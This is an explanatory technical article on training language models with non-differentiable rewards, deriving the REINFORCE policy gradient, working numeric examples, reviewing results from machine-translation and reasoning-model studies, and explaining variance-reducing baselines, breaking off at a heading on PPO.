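# Training a language model on a reward that cannot be differentiated, with a learned model of human preference as the reward

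## Why ordinary training cannot use a score given to a finished text

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to produce text that people judge to be good. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a text, the text receives a score, and the training program makes high-scoring texts more likely. RLHF uses this technique because ordinary training cannot use a score given to a finished text. A second network, trained on human judgements, supplies the scores, because people cannot score enough texts themselves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

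### What a language model computes

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The text at the start is the prompt, $x$. The whole text that the model writes in answer is the completion, $y$. Multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens gives the probability of the completion:

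$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $\theta$ is the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models of two sizes on human judgements, and the larger had 6.7 billion parameters. A language model is thus a probability distribution over completions. In reinforcement learning it is called a policy, hence the letter $\pi$.

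The distribution covers a very large set of texts. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) puts a typical vocabulary at 10,000 words or more and a typical sentence at 10 to 30 words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ possible 20-word sentences.

### Next-token training

Training changes the parameters $\theta$ using a gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how fast some quantity rises when that parameter rises slightly. The training program moves all the parameters a small step along the gradient, or against it if the quantity should fall, and then computes a new gradient. The standard algorithm for computing gradients is backpropagation, which starts from the final number and applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through every operation until it reaches the parameters. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation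 Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) points out that backpropagation is enough only when the final number is a deterministic, differentiable function of the parameters.

Next-token training meets the condition. The program takes a text $w_1, \dots, w_T$ that a person wrote and computes a loss, a number that training should lower:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

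At each position, the loss is small if the model gave the actual next token a high probability and large if it gave a low one. Minimising the sum of these losses is maximum likelihood training, which adjusts the parameters to make the human text as probable as possible. The text is fixed and the probabilities change smoothly with $\theta$, so the chain rule can be used to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every parameter. Developers use this loss to train on bulk text and then to fine-tune on examples of the behaviour they want.

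### What the next-token loss leaves out

The loss measures how well a model predicts human text, not how good the model's own text is. In *Lecture 7* of Stanford's 2026 course on natural language processing, Yang starts with tasks that have no right answer. The prompt "Write me a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper" has many good answers, but the loss on a training example falls only as the model gives more probability to the one story in the dataset.

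Her other complaint is that the loss penalises all wrong tokens equally. The example is the sentence "Avatar is a fantasy TV show". Replacing "fantasy" with "adventure" would be a forgivable error, but replacing it with "musical" would mislead anyone who had not seen the show. Suppose the model gives "fantasy" a probability of 0.6, "adventure" 0.3 and "musical" 0.1. The loss at that position is $-\log 0.6$, or about 0.51. If the last two probabilities were swapped, "musical" would become the model's most likely error, but the loss would still be 0.51 because it depends only on the probability of the right token.

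That slightly understates what next-token training can do. Over a large dataset "adventure" probably follows such openings more often than "musical", so the model will learn to favour it. But the model is learning which word is more frequent, and a frequent error can still be serious. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, give a more serious example of the problem when they say that maximum likelihood does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing the wrong synonym. They add that it trains a model to put probability on every human demonstration, including the poor ones.

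Training also differs from use in a way that Ranzato and colleagues call exposure bias. The model always continues human text in training but continues its own text in use, so an early mistake leaves it with an opening unlike those it trained on, and errors accumulate. Mixing some of the model's own words into the training inputs is an obvious repair, but word-by-word targets from a human text are of little use once the model has departed from that text. In their example, the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk". The fifth word of the human sentence is "walk", so the loss pushes the model to say "walk" twice.

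### The expected reward

The alternative is to let the model finish and then score the result. A reward $R(x, y)$ is a single number measuring how good completion $y$ is as an answer to prompt $x$. Yang illustrates it with a news report of a magnitude 4.2 earthquake in San Francisco and two summaries of it. The first mentions the earthquake, the minor damage and the absence of injuries, and gets 8.0. The second mentions that the Bay Area has good weather but is prone to earthquakes and wildfires, and gets 1.2. The second is fluent and a reasonable description of the Bay Area, but it fails to summarise the article. Because no particular word in it is the mistake, only a judgement of the whole text can detect the failure.

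The goal of training is then to make the reward high on average, over prompts from some collection $D$ and over the completions that the policy produces for them. Yang, in *Learning from Human Preferences*, a lecture for another Stanford course, writes this expected reward in a form equivalent to:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big]$$

For one prompt, $J$ is the sum, over all possible completions, of each completion's probability times its reward. If the policy could produce only the two earthquake summaries, each with probability one half, $J$ would be 0.5 × 8.0 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 4.6. If training raised the probability of the good summary to 0.9, $J$ would be 7.32. The summaries and their scores would stay the same. Only the probabilities would change, and they are smooth functions of $\theta$.

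So $J$ does have a gradient, but nobody can compute it exactly, because that would mean scoring and adding up $10^{80}$ terms. A training program has to work from a few completions sampled from the policy and their scores. In reinforcement learning terms, one can treat each token as an action or treat the whole completion as a single action. Lambert notes in *Lecture 3* of his course that many implementations do the latter. Either way, the external score comes only once, for the finished text. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compares this to Go, where the reward comes only at the end of the game.

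### Where backpropagation stops

A language model's parameters determine token probabilities, the program samples tokens from those probabilities, and a scorer turns the sampled text into a number. Backpropagating from that number to the parameters requires, by the chain rule, a derivative of the score with respect to the text and a derivative of the text with respect to the parameters. Either derivative can be missing, each for a different reason.

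The scorer may have no derivative. The most important scorer is a person, and Wolfe's *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes a human score as "a bit of a black box". Nobody can write down the function that connects the text to the number, so nobody can differentiate it. A program's score can also lack a useful derivative, even when its code is public. BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. This count rises in whole steps and is flat between them. The same is true of a program that checks a mathematical answer and returns pass or fail.

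The sampled text does not change smoothly with the parameters, and this would be true even if the scorer were differentiable. With the probabilities from the *Avatar* example, the program draws a token by picking a random number between 0 and 1. It returns "fantasy" if the number is below 0.6, "adventure" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "musical" otherwise. A random number of 0.42 therefore gives "fantasy". If a small change to the parameters raises the probability of "fantasy" to 0.601 and lowers that of "adventure", the same random number still gives "fantasy". The text has not changed, so the derivative is zero.

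The derivative would be zero for nearly every other random number too. The exceptions are the numbers between 0.6 and 0.601, for which the token changes from "adventure" to "fantasy". Those changes occur in one draw in a thousand and account for the entire change in the expected reward, but a derivative taken along any single draw misses them. Averaging over more samples does not help, because the average of many zeros is zero, while the true gradient of $J$ is generally not. Schulman and colleagues give the general rule that one may swap the order of averaging and differentiating only if the score is a continuous function of the parameters for every fixed value of the random number. A step function is not continuous. Always taking the most probable token, instead of drawing one, has the same defect, because the choice stays the same until another token becomes more probable and then changes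 abruptly.

Researchers encountered the sampling problem even without a human scorer when they tried to apply generative adversarial networks (GANs) to text. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces artificial data, and a discriminator, a second network that estimates whether a given item is real. The discriminator is differentiable, so with images its gradient can pass back through the picture and indicate that a pixel should be slightly brighter. With text, a slight change is usually meaningless because, as Yu and colleagues observe, the vocabulary probably holds no token that corresponds to it. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs accordingly states that a generator trained with standard backpropagation cannot have discrete output, and *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (2016) describes the backpropagated gradients as always zero. The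 latter paper replaces the sampling step with a smooth approximation. Yu and colleagues kept the discrete tokens and used reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's output as the reward.

The two problems can therefore occur separately or together:

| | The scorer is a differentiable network | The scorer is a person, or a program that counts or checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous output, such as an image** | Backpropagation works | Blocked at the scorer |
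| **Discrete output, such as text** | Blocked at the sampling of tokens | Blocked at both |

RLHF begins in the bottom right-hand cell. Replacing the person with a neural network that predicts their judgement moves it one cell to the left, where the reward is differentiable but backpropagation is still blocked because the text is sampled. A differentiable reward therefore does not by itself make reinforcement learning unnecessary for sampled text.

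### Any reward, and then an affordable one

Yang presents the case for RLHF in two steps. First, policy gradients, a family of reinforcement learning methods, estimate how to change $\theta$ from sampled completions and their scores alone, so a language model can train on any reward, differentiable or not. However, the true reward comes from people, and keeping them in the training loop is expensive. The second step is therefore to treat predicting human preferences as a separate machine-learning problem, an idea for which she cites work by Knox and Stone from 2009. Developers collect a dataset of human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and optimise the policy against the reward model's output.

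In this argument, the reward model replaces human scorers because they cost too much. It does not need to make the reward differentiable, since policy gradients work without a differentiable reward.

Policy gradients and learned reward models can also be used separately. Ranzato and colleagues trained text generators with a policy gradient on BLEU and on ROUGE, a similar overlap measure for summaries, without a model of human preference. Lambert notes that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 learn through the same policy-gradient algorithms, with a program that verifies answers in place of a reward model. A reward model is also useful without a policy gradient. One can sample several completions, score them all and keep the best, which Yang's lecture describes as a simple baseline that works well.

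Either step can fail even when the other works. Training can make poor use of an accurate reward model if the gradient estimate is noisy, and an excellent gradient estimate will raise the score from an inaccurate reward model as efficiently as the score from an accurate one.

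## How a policy gradient learns from a score without differentiating it

A small change to a language model's parameters usually leaves a sampled text unchanged, but it does change the probability of that text. Policy gradients therefore differentiate the probability by backpropagation, and use the score only to set how strongly to raise or lower that probability.

### The derivation

Take a single prompt $x$. The expected reward is a sum over all possible completions, and training needs the gradient of that sum:

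$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Within each term the reward is a fixed number, because the score of a given text does not depend on the parameters of the model that wrote it. It can therefore move outside the gradient, as any constant can:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

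In this line, the reward is only a multiplier. The formula uses its value for each completion but not its derivative, so the reward can be a person's rating or a count of matching words as well as a smooth function.

One obstacle remains. The sum still runs over something like $10^{80}$ texts, and sampling from the policy cannot estimate it directly, because the terms no longer carry the policy's probabilities as weights. The chain rule puts the weights back. The derivative of a logarithm is one over its argument, so

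$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Substituting this into the sum gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

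The result is an average over completions that the policy generates, so a program can estimate it from a few of them. The logarithm's gradient includes a division by $\pi_\theta$, which corrects for how often each completion appears. An improbable completion appears rarely, but its contribution is proportionally larger when it does. With many prompts, the program averages over the prompts too.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists this log-derivative trick among the field's foundational tools. It is also called the score-function estimator, where "score" is the statistical term for the gradient of a log-probability and does not refer to the reward.

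In the *Avatar* example, the derivative along a single draw was zero because the drawn word stayed the same. But that word's log probability rose, and the policy gradient multiplies its rate of increase by the reward.

### From the formula to a training step

The probability of a completion is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. So

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

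Each term on the right is the gradient of the next-token loss at one position, with the sign reversed. Software for next-token training therefore already computes most of what the policy gradient requires.

In place of the full average, the program samples $m$ completions $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(m)}$ and computes

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} R(x, y^{(i)})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{(i)} \mid x)$$

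It then changes the parameters by $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \hat{g}$, where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Yang explains that the term "reinforcement learning" refers to how this update makes good actions more likely to happen again. A positive reward raises the probability of the sampled completion, and a negative reward lowers it.

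The code differs only slightly from that of ordinary fine-tuning. The model's own completion replaces the human text, and the reward multiplies the loss. A completion with a reward of 2 counts as much as two copies of the same completion with a reward of 1. After each update, the program samples new completions, because the update changed the policy and the formula averages over what the current policy writes.

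REINFORCE multiplies the gradient for every token in a completion by the same number. If a summary gets a reward of 8.0, the gradient for its most informative word is multiplied by 8.0, and so is the gradient for every "the". A single estimate therefore doesn't show which words raised the score. The model learns this only statistically, over many completions, because useful words tend to occur with high rewards while words that make no difference occur with high and low rewards alike.

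### Three completions

The reader can check all of this by hand for a policy that can produce only three completions. Completions A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and 3, so C has the highest reward but is the least likely. The expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1.

Networks do not output probabilities directly. They output one unrestricted number per option, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Raising one logit raises that option's probability and lowers the others. The derivative of $\log p_j$ with respect to $z_i$ is $1 - p_i$ if $i$ and $j$ are the same option and $-p_i$ otherwise. Putting this into the policy gradient gives

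$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i R_i - p_i \sum_j p_j R_j = p_i (R_i - J)$$

An option's logit should rise if its reward is above the current average and fall if it is below, in proportion to how often the option occurs. For a step of size 1:

| Completion | Probability | Reward | Gradient on the logit | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × (1 − 1.1) = −0.05 | 0.483 |
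| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 × (0 − 1.1) = −0.33 | 0.219 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 × (3 − 1.1) = +0.38 | 0.297 |

The expected reward rises from 1.1 to about 1.375. This did not require differentiating the rewards, so the numbers 1, 0 and 3 could have come from a person, a program or a dice throw made in advance.

This is the exact gradient, which a real program cannot compute because it never sees all the completions. Suppose it samples just one. The estimate is then the reward times the gradient of the log-probability, and it depends heavily on which completion comes up:

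| Completion drawn | How often | Estimate for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.5, −0.3, −0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 0.2 | −1.5, −0.9, +2.4 |

Averaging the rows, weighted by how often each occurs, gives −0.05, −0.33 and +0.38, which matches the exact gradient. The REINFORCE estimate is therefore right on average, but in this raw form it is very noisy. No single row resembles the average, and half the time the estimate raises A, whose reward is below the mean, and lowers C, which has the highest reward.

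A real network also differs from the example in that its logits all depend on the same parameters. An update for one completion therefore changes the probabilities of others, including answers to prompts that the program has not used. Without shared parameters, training on a few thousand prompts would improve only the answers to those prompts.

### What "any reward" requires

The derivation requires the scorer to return a number for each completion the policy samples, but not to explain that number or to score text the policy did not write. The scores can also be inconsistent. If a person is equally likely to give the same summary a 7 or a 9, the gradient estimate is correct on average for a reward of 8, provided that the variation does not depend on the model's parameters.

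The estimate must also have finite variance, so that its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Four times as many samples then halve the error. Training programs cap the length of completions, so only finitely many completions are possible. If scores lie between fixed limits, each completion has a finite score and the variance is finite. In practice, the concern is that the variance can still be very large.

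The last requirement is easier to violate. The reward must not depend on $\theta$ except through the choice of completion. If it does, the product rule adds a term that REINFORCE leaves out:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x, y)\big]$$

When a policy grades its own work, each training step also changes the grader, unless the program uses a frozen copy for grading. The usual policy-gradient estimate ignores the effect of that change on the reward. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) mentions a translation system called SSR-Zero that uses one language model as both translator and evaluator.

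The program must sample completions from the same distribution that it differentiates. If it samples only from the ten most probable tokens at each position but computes gradients for the full distribution, it averages over the wrong set of texts.

### Completions the policy never samples

Under these conditions REINFORCE moves the policy towards higher expected reward, but it can learn only from the completions that are sampled. If the program draws eight completions in the three-completion example, the chance that none of them is C is $0.8^8$, or about 17%. If C had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.2, that chance would be 99.2%. When C is not drawn, its reward has no effect on the update, whether it is 3 or 3,000. Worse, when rewards are positive, each draw of A lowers the logit of C, so a good completion becomes less likely until it happens to be sampled.

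Nor does a constant reward teach anything. If A, B and C all get 1, then $J = 1$ and every $p_i(R_i - J)$ is zero. The same holds for any policy, since the probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

This holds only on average, and a single draw still moves the policy. With a constant reward of 1, a step of size 1 after drawing A would raise A's probability from 0.5 to 0.68, only because A came up. Machine translation researchers later argued over how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from such movements.

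### Training on BLEU and ROUGE

Early attempts to train text generators this way used scores that count overlapping words, chiefly because researchers already evaluated their systems with them. Ranzato and colleagues tried plain REINFORCE in 2015 and could not get it to converge in a reasonable time. A randomly initialised model chooses among some 10,000 words at each step, and almost nothing it writes receives a reward worth reinforcing. They describe the problem using perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between. Perplexity is close to 10,000 for a random model and about 50 for a good language model trained on one of their datasets.

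Ranzato and colleagues' solution, MIXER, moves gradually from maximum likelihood training to REINFORCE. It first trains the network on human texts with the next-token loss. It then keeps that loss for most of each sequence and applies REINFORCE only to the last two or three words, which the model writes itself. After some passes through the data, it extends the model's share by another two or three words, and it repeats this until REINFORCE covers the whole sequence. The model therefore always starts exploring from a sensible opening. They found both parts necessary, since training also failed to get started when they mixed the two losses without the gradual schedule.

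They tested MIXER on three tasks: writing headlines for news articles from their first sentences, translating German subtitles of TED talks into English, and captioning photographs. The reward for headlines was ROUGE-2, which measures how many of the word pairs in a human headline the model's headline contains. For the other two tasks it was BLEU. The scores are for text generated by always taking the most probable word:

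| Task and measure | Maximum likelihood | MIXER |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.73 |
| Captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 29.16 |

These are gains on the measure that served as the reward. On headlines, Ranzato and colleagues also measured the BLEU score of the model trained on ROUGE-2. It scored 5.80, below the 8.16 of the model trained by maximum likelihood and the 9.32 of a model trained on BLEU. Training on one count of matching words had lowered the score on another. The headlines themselves are another reason for caution. One article began with the Greek prime minister's warning that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical extra measures. In MIXER's headline, the condition became a statement of fact, that Greece "does not take radical measures".

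Word-overlap rewards are still in use. *RVLF* (2025), a framework for translating sign language, trains on a weighted sum of BLEU and a variant of ROUGE.

### Whether the reward caused the gains

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether such gains came from the reward. They trained a German-to-English system further with REINFORCE and a BLEU-based reward, which raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1, the score rose to 30.72.

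"On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation" proposes an explanation called peakiness. A policy mostly samples the tokens it already favours, so early updates mostly raise the probability of those tokens, whether or not better ones exist. This concentrates the distribution, which tends to improve BLEU. The same tendency appeared in a simulation with a constant reward, where a single update was far more likely to increase the combined probability of the ten most probable tokens than to reduce it.

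In another simulation, Choshen and colleagues tested how far REINFORCE can promote a good token that starts with a low rank. They used realistic starting probabilities for 30,715 tokens and assigned a reward of 2 to the right token, 1 to the ten tokens that were initially most probable, and 0 to the rest. Within 100,000 steps, the right token reached first place only if it had started second. If it started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In their real translation system, when the right token was not already first, it was fourth or lower about half the time. They concluded that REINFORCE is likely to help only where the pretrained model is already nearly correct.

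Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, pointed out that the control experiment had rewarded a model on data it had already learned from, where there was little left to gain. They ran the comparison in that setting and in a second one, in which a model trained on other material had to adapt to TED talks. The table gives BLEU scores, with the best of their variants that learn from one sample at a time in the last column:

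| | Before reinforcement learning | Constant reward | BLEU-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choshen and colleagues, familiar data | 30.31 | 30.72 | 30.73 |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer, familiar data | 34.12 | 34.13 | 34.51 |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer, new domain | 20.35 | 20.35 | 24.86 |

In the new domain, the informative reward added 4.5 points and the constant reward added nothing. Even with the learning rate cut to a tenth, the constant reward produced an average gain of only 0.09. Peakiness cannot explain the difference, because the constant reward concentrated the distribution at least as much as the informative reward did. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also observed that sampling with more exploration moved correct tokens up from the lowest ranks, which Choshen and colleagues had feared was nearly impossible.

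The later experiment is more convincing on whether rewards matter, since it gave the model something to learn, but it does not overturn the warning about sampling. Kiegeland and Kreutzer themselves say that all their methods would fail from a random start, because no sampled translation would receive any reward. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference translations reached 29.38, well above any of the reward-trained models. A score gives much less information than a worked answer, so reinforcement learning makes most sense where nobody has the answer but someone or something can score attempts.

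The dispute also involved a rival method called minimum risk training, which samples several translations of a sentence, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and differentiates the average reward under the rescaled probabilities. Choshen and colleagues proved that this does not in general maximise expected reward. In their one-parameter counterexample, the best value is 0.25 but the method settles near 0.295, which lowers the expected reward only slightly, from 0.5625 to about 0.560. They note that in other examples the gap in the parameter could be arbitrarily large. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's new-domain test, however, minimum risk training scored 27.08, more than 2 points above the best policy-gradient variant. REINFORCE's gradient estimates are correct on average, but this evidently helps less when they are so noisy.

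In a larger test, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained NLLB-200, an existing multilingual translation system, on 13 languages. They used GRPO, a more recent policy-gradient method, and took the reward from two networks that estimate translation quality without a human reference translation. All 13 languages improved on chrF++, which measures the overlap of characters and words with a reference translation and was not part of the reward. For the larger of the two model sizes, the gains ranged from about 0.1 points for Arabic to 5.03 for Traditional Chinese, and tended to be largest for the languages the system had originally translated worst.

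Traditional Chinese is a peculiar case because NLLB-200 is known to confuse it with Simplified Chinese. A model that mixes up the two scripts probably still gives the right characters a fair probability, which is all reinforcement learning needs, so this result need not contradict the idea that a model must already be nearly correct. In a small study covering four languages, human judges noticed the large gains but not the small ones.

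### Rewards from answer checkers and unit tests

A reward is less ambiguous when it comes from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. For a math problem, the program extracts the final answer from the completion and compares it with the known solution. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against unit tests, which check the output for given inputs. The reward is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, but it could also be the fraction of tests passed.

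With a pass-or-fail reward, the expected reward is the pass rate, so raising $J$ means solving more problems. In the plain REINFORCE estimate, failures are multiplied by 0, so the update is next-token training on the model's own successful attempts. No person has to write a solution. But a checker that looks only at the final answer also rewards a lucky guess at the end of a bad argument, and every step of that argument gets the same credit. Learning is again limited by what the model samples. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries, eight attempts will all fail 99.2% of the time.

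DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason at length before answering, is the best-known product of this approach. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *MT-R1-Zero* that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward came from simple rules, which checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a set format. They wanted to train a reasoning model for translation in the same way, but a sentence has many good translations and no rule can recognise them all. So they kept the format rule and replaced the answer check with a quality score.

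The model had to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its translation between another. If a pattern-matching program found the format wrong, the reward was −3, however good the translation. If the format was right, the reward was 1 plus a quality score. Feng and colleagues first used BLEU as the quality score, then COMETKiwi, a network trained on human ratings of translations, and then the sum of the two. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on 13,130 examples, sampling eight completions per prompt. Training took about 13 hours on four graphics processors.

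The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, had the following results on English-to-Chinese translation. XCOMET, in the last column, is another network that estimates translation quality, and no reward included it.

| Quality score in the reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 15.90 | 52.05 | 67.13 |
| BLEU | 33.70 | 60.58 | 65.67 |
| COMETKiwi | 24.32 | 69.75 | 76.92 |
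| Both | 36.27 | 65.05 | 72.10 |

Training on BLEU more than doubled BLEU and slightly lowered XCOMET, much as MIXER's training on ROUGE had lowered BLEU ten years earlier. Training on COMETKiwi raised XCOMET the most, though both are networks that estimate translation quality and may well make some of the same errors. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters and the combined reward, averaged 62.25 over the three measures, against 61.86 for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

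Feng and colleagues see an advantage in a continuous quality score because it distinguishes between two correctly formatted translations, which a pass-or-fail score would not do. *R1-T1* (2025), which also trained a reasoning model for translation, warns that the continuous signal from COMET, a related network, may make the updates unstable. *DeepTrans* (2025) objects to using COMET as the reward because it does not evaluate literary translation well.

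Developers often respond to such weaknesses by adding scores together, which a policy gradient permits without further mathematics. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) uses the sum

$$R = r_{\text{RM}} + 0.05\, r_{\text{BLEU}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The first term is the output of a learned reward model, usually between −3 and 3. The second is BLEU, which contributes between 0 and 5. The third is 0 if the output is valid JSON, a standard data format, with the translation in the right place, and −5 if it is not. The update treats the neural network, the word count and the yes-or-no check in the same way. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), on a translation model from Tencent, describes a reward that combines a quality network, a grade from another language model, a check on terminology and a penalty for repetition. The penalty is there because models tended to repeat themselves in the later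 stages of reinforcement learning, which could make training collapse.

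## How the gradient estimate is made stable enough to use

REINFORCE's gradient estimates are correct on average, but they vary so much that many training steps lower the expected reward. Developers subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce this variance, and they limit how far one batch of completions can move the policy.

### Why the estimate is noisy

The gradient estimate from one completion is the completion's reward multiplied by a sum with one term per token. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, trace the noise to both factors. Each token's term averages to zero over the possible draws of that token, so the sum behaves like a random walk, and its expected squared length grows with the number of tokens. The reward then scales the whole sum, which can have hundreds of terms.

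Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) show in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the variance of a gradient estimate from one completion is at most a constant times the number of tokens. This upper bound does not establish that the variance actually grows with length, so they also measured the noise in simulated control tasks, where they could compute a nearly exact gradient for comparison. Their noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single estimate divided by the squared magnitude of the average estimate. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the noise scale of one common estimator rose from 144 for runs of 5 actions to 4,032 for runs of 200.

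They also give an approximate formula for how well a batch of $B$ samples points in the right direction:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat g_B, g)] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu / B}}$$

The cosine is 1 if the estimate $\hat g_B$ points in the same direction as the true gradient $g$ and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. The constant $c$ is the cosine for an infinitely large batch, which is 1 for an estimator that is right on average. With $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}032$, a batch of 64 gives a cosine of about 0.12, and a batch of 4,032 gives 0.71.

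Language models can fail abruptly under such noise. Li and colleagues describe runs in which a model improved for hundreds of steps before the size of the gradient surged and the model's test scores collapsed.

### Subtracting a baseline

The cheapest remedy is to subtract a number $b$, the baseline, from every reward. The difference $R - b$ is the advantage, and it replaces the reward in the policy gradient. The average stays the same:

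$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta J(\theta) - b\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

The second expectation is zero because the probabilities of all completions always sum to one. For the same reason, a constant reward gives a gradient estimate that averages to zero.

The proof moves $b$ outside the expectation, so $b$ must not depend on the completion whose reward it is subtracted from. It may depend on the prompt or on other completions. When each token has its own baseline, that baseline may also depend on the tokens before it. Setting $b$ equal to the completion's own reward would break this rule, and the gradient estimate would always be zero, so it would have no noise but the model would learn nothing.

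In the three-completion example, A, B and C had probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and 3, with an average reward of 1.1. These are the single-sample estimates of the gradient on C's logit:

| Completion drawn | How often | No baseline | Baseline 1.1 | All rewards raised by 10, no baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.20 | +0.02 | −2.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.00 | +0.22 | −2.00 |
| C | 0.2 | +2.40 | +1.52 | +10.40 |
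| **Mean** | | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| **Variance** | | 1.03 | 0.33 | 25.1 |

Without a baseline, drawing A lowers the probability of C. With the baseline, every draw raises it, because A and B now have negative advantages and lowering their probabilities leaves more for C. To reduce the typical error to a tenth of the gradient, a program would need to average over about 710 completions without the baseline and 230 with it.

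Adding 10 to every reward does not change which completion is best, but the program would then need about 17,400 completions. If the baseline also rises by 10, to 11.1, the variance is 0.33 again. Many scores have an arbitrary zero point, and without a baseline, that choice could determine whether the program learns quickly or hardly at all.

The average reward is not quite the best choice. Li and colleagues give the classical formula for the baseline that minimises the variance:

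$$b^*(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\, \lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \rVert^2\big]}$$

The baseline $b^*$ is an average reward in which completions with large gradients count for more, since they contribute most of the noise. In the example, $b^*$ is about 1.25 for the three logits together and gives a total variance of 0.72, against 0.74 for the plain average and 1.70 for no baseline. Computing $b^*$ exactly requires a separate gradient for every completion, so most programs use an estimate of the plain average instead, and differ mainly in how they estimate it.

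### PPO: a learned baseline and a limited step

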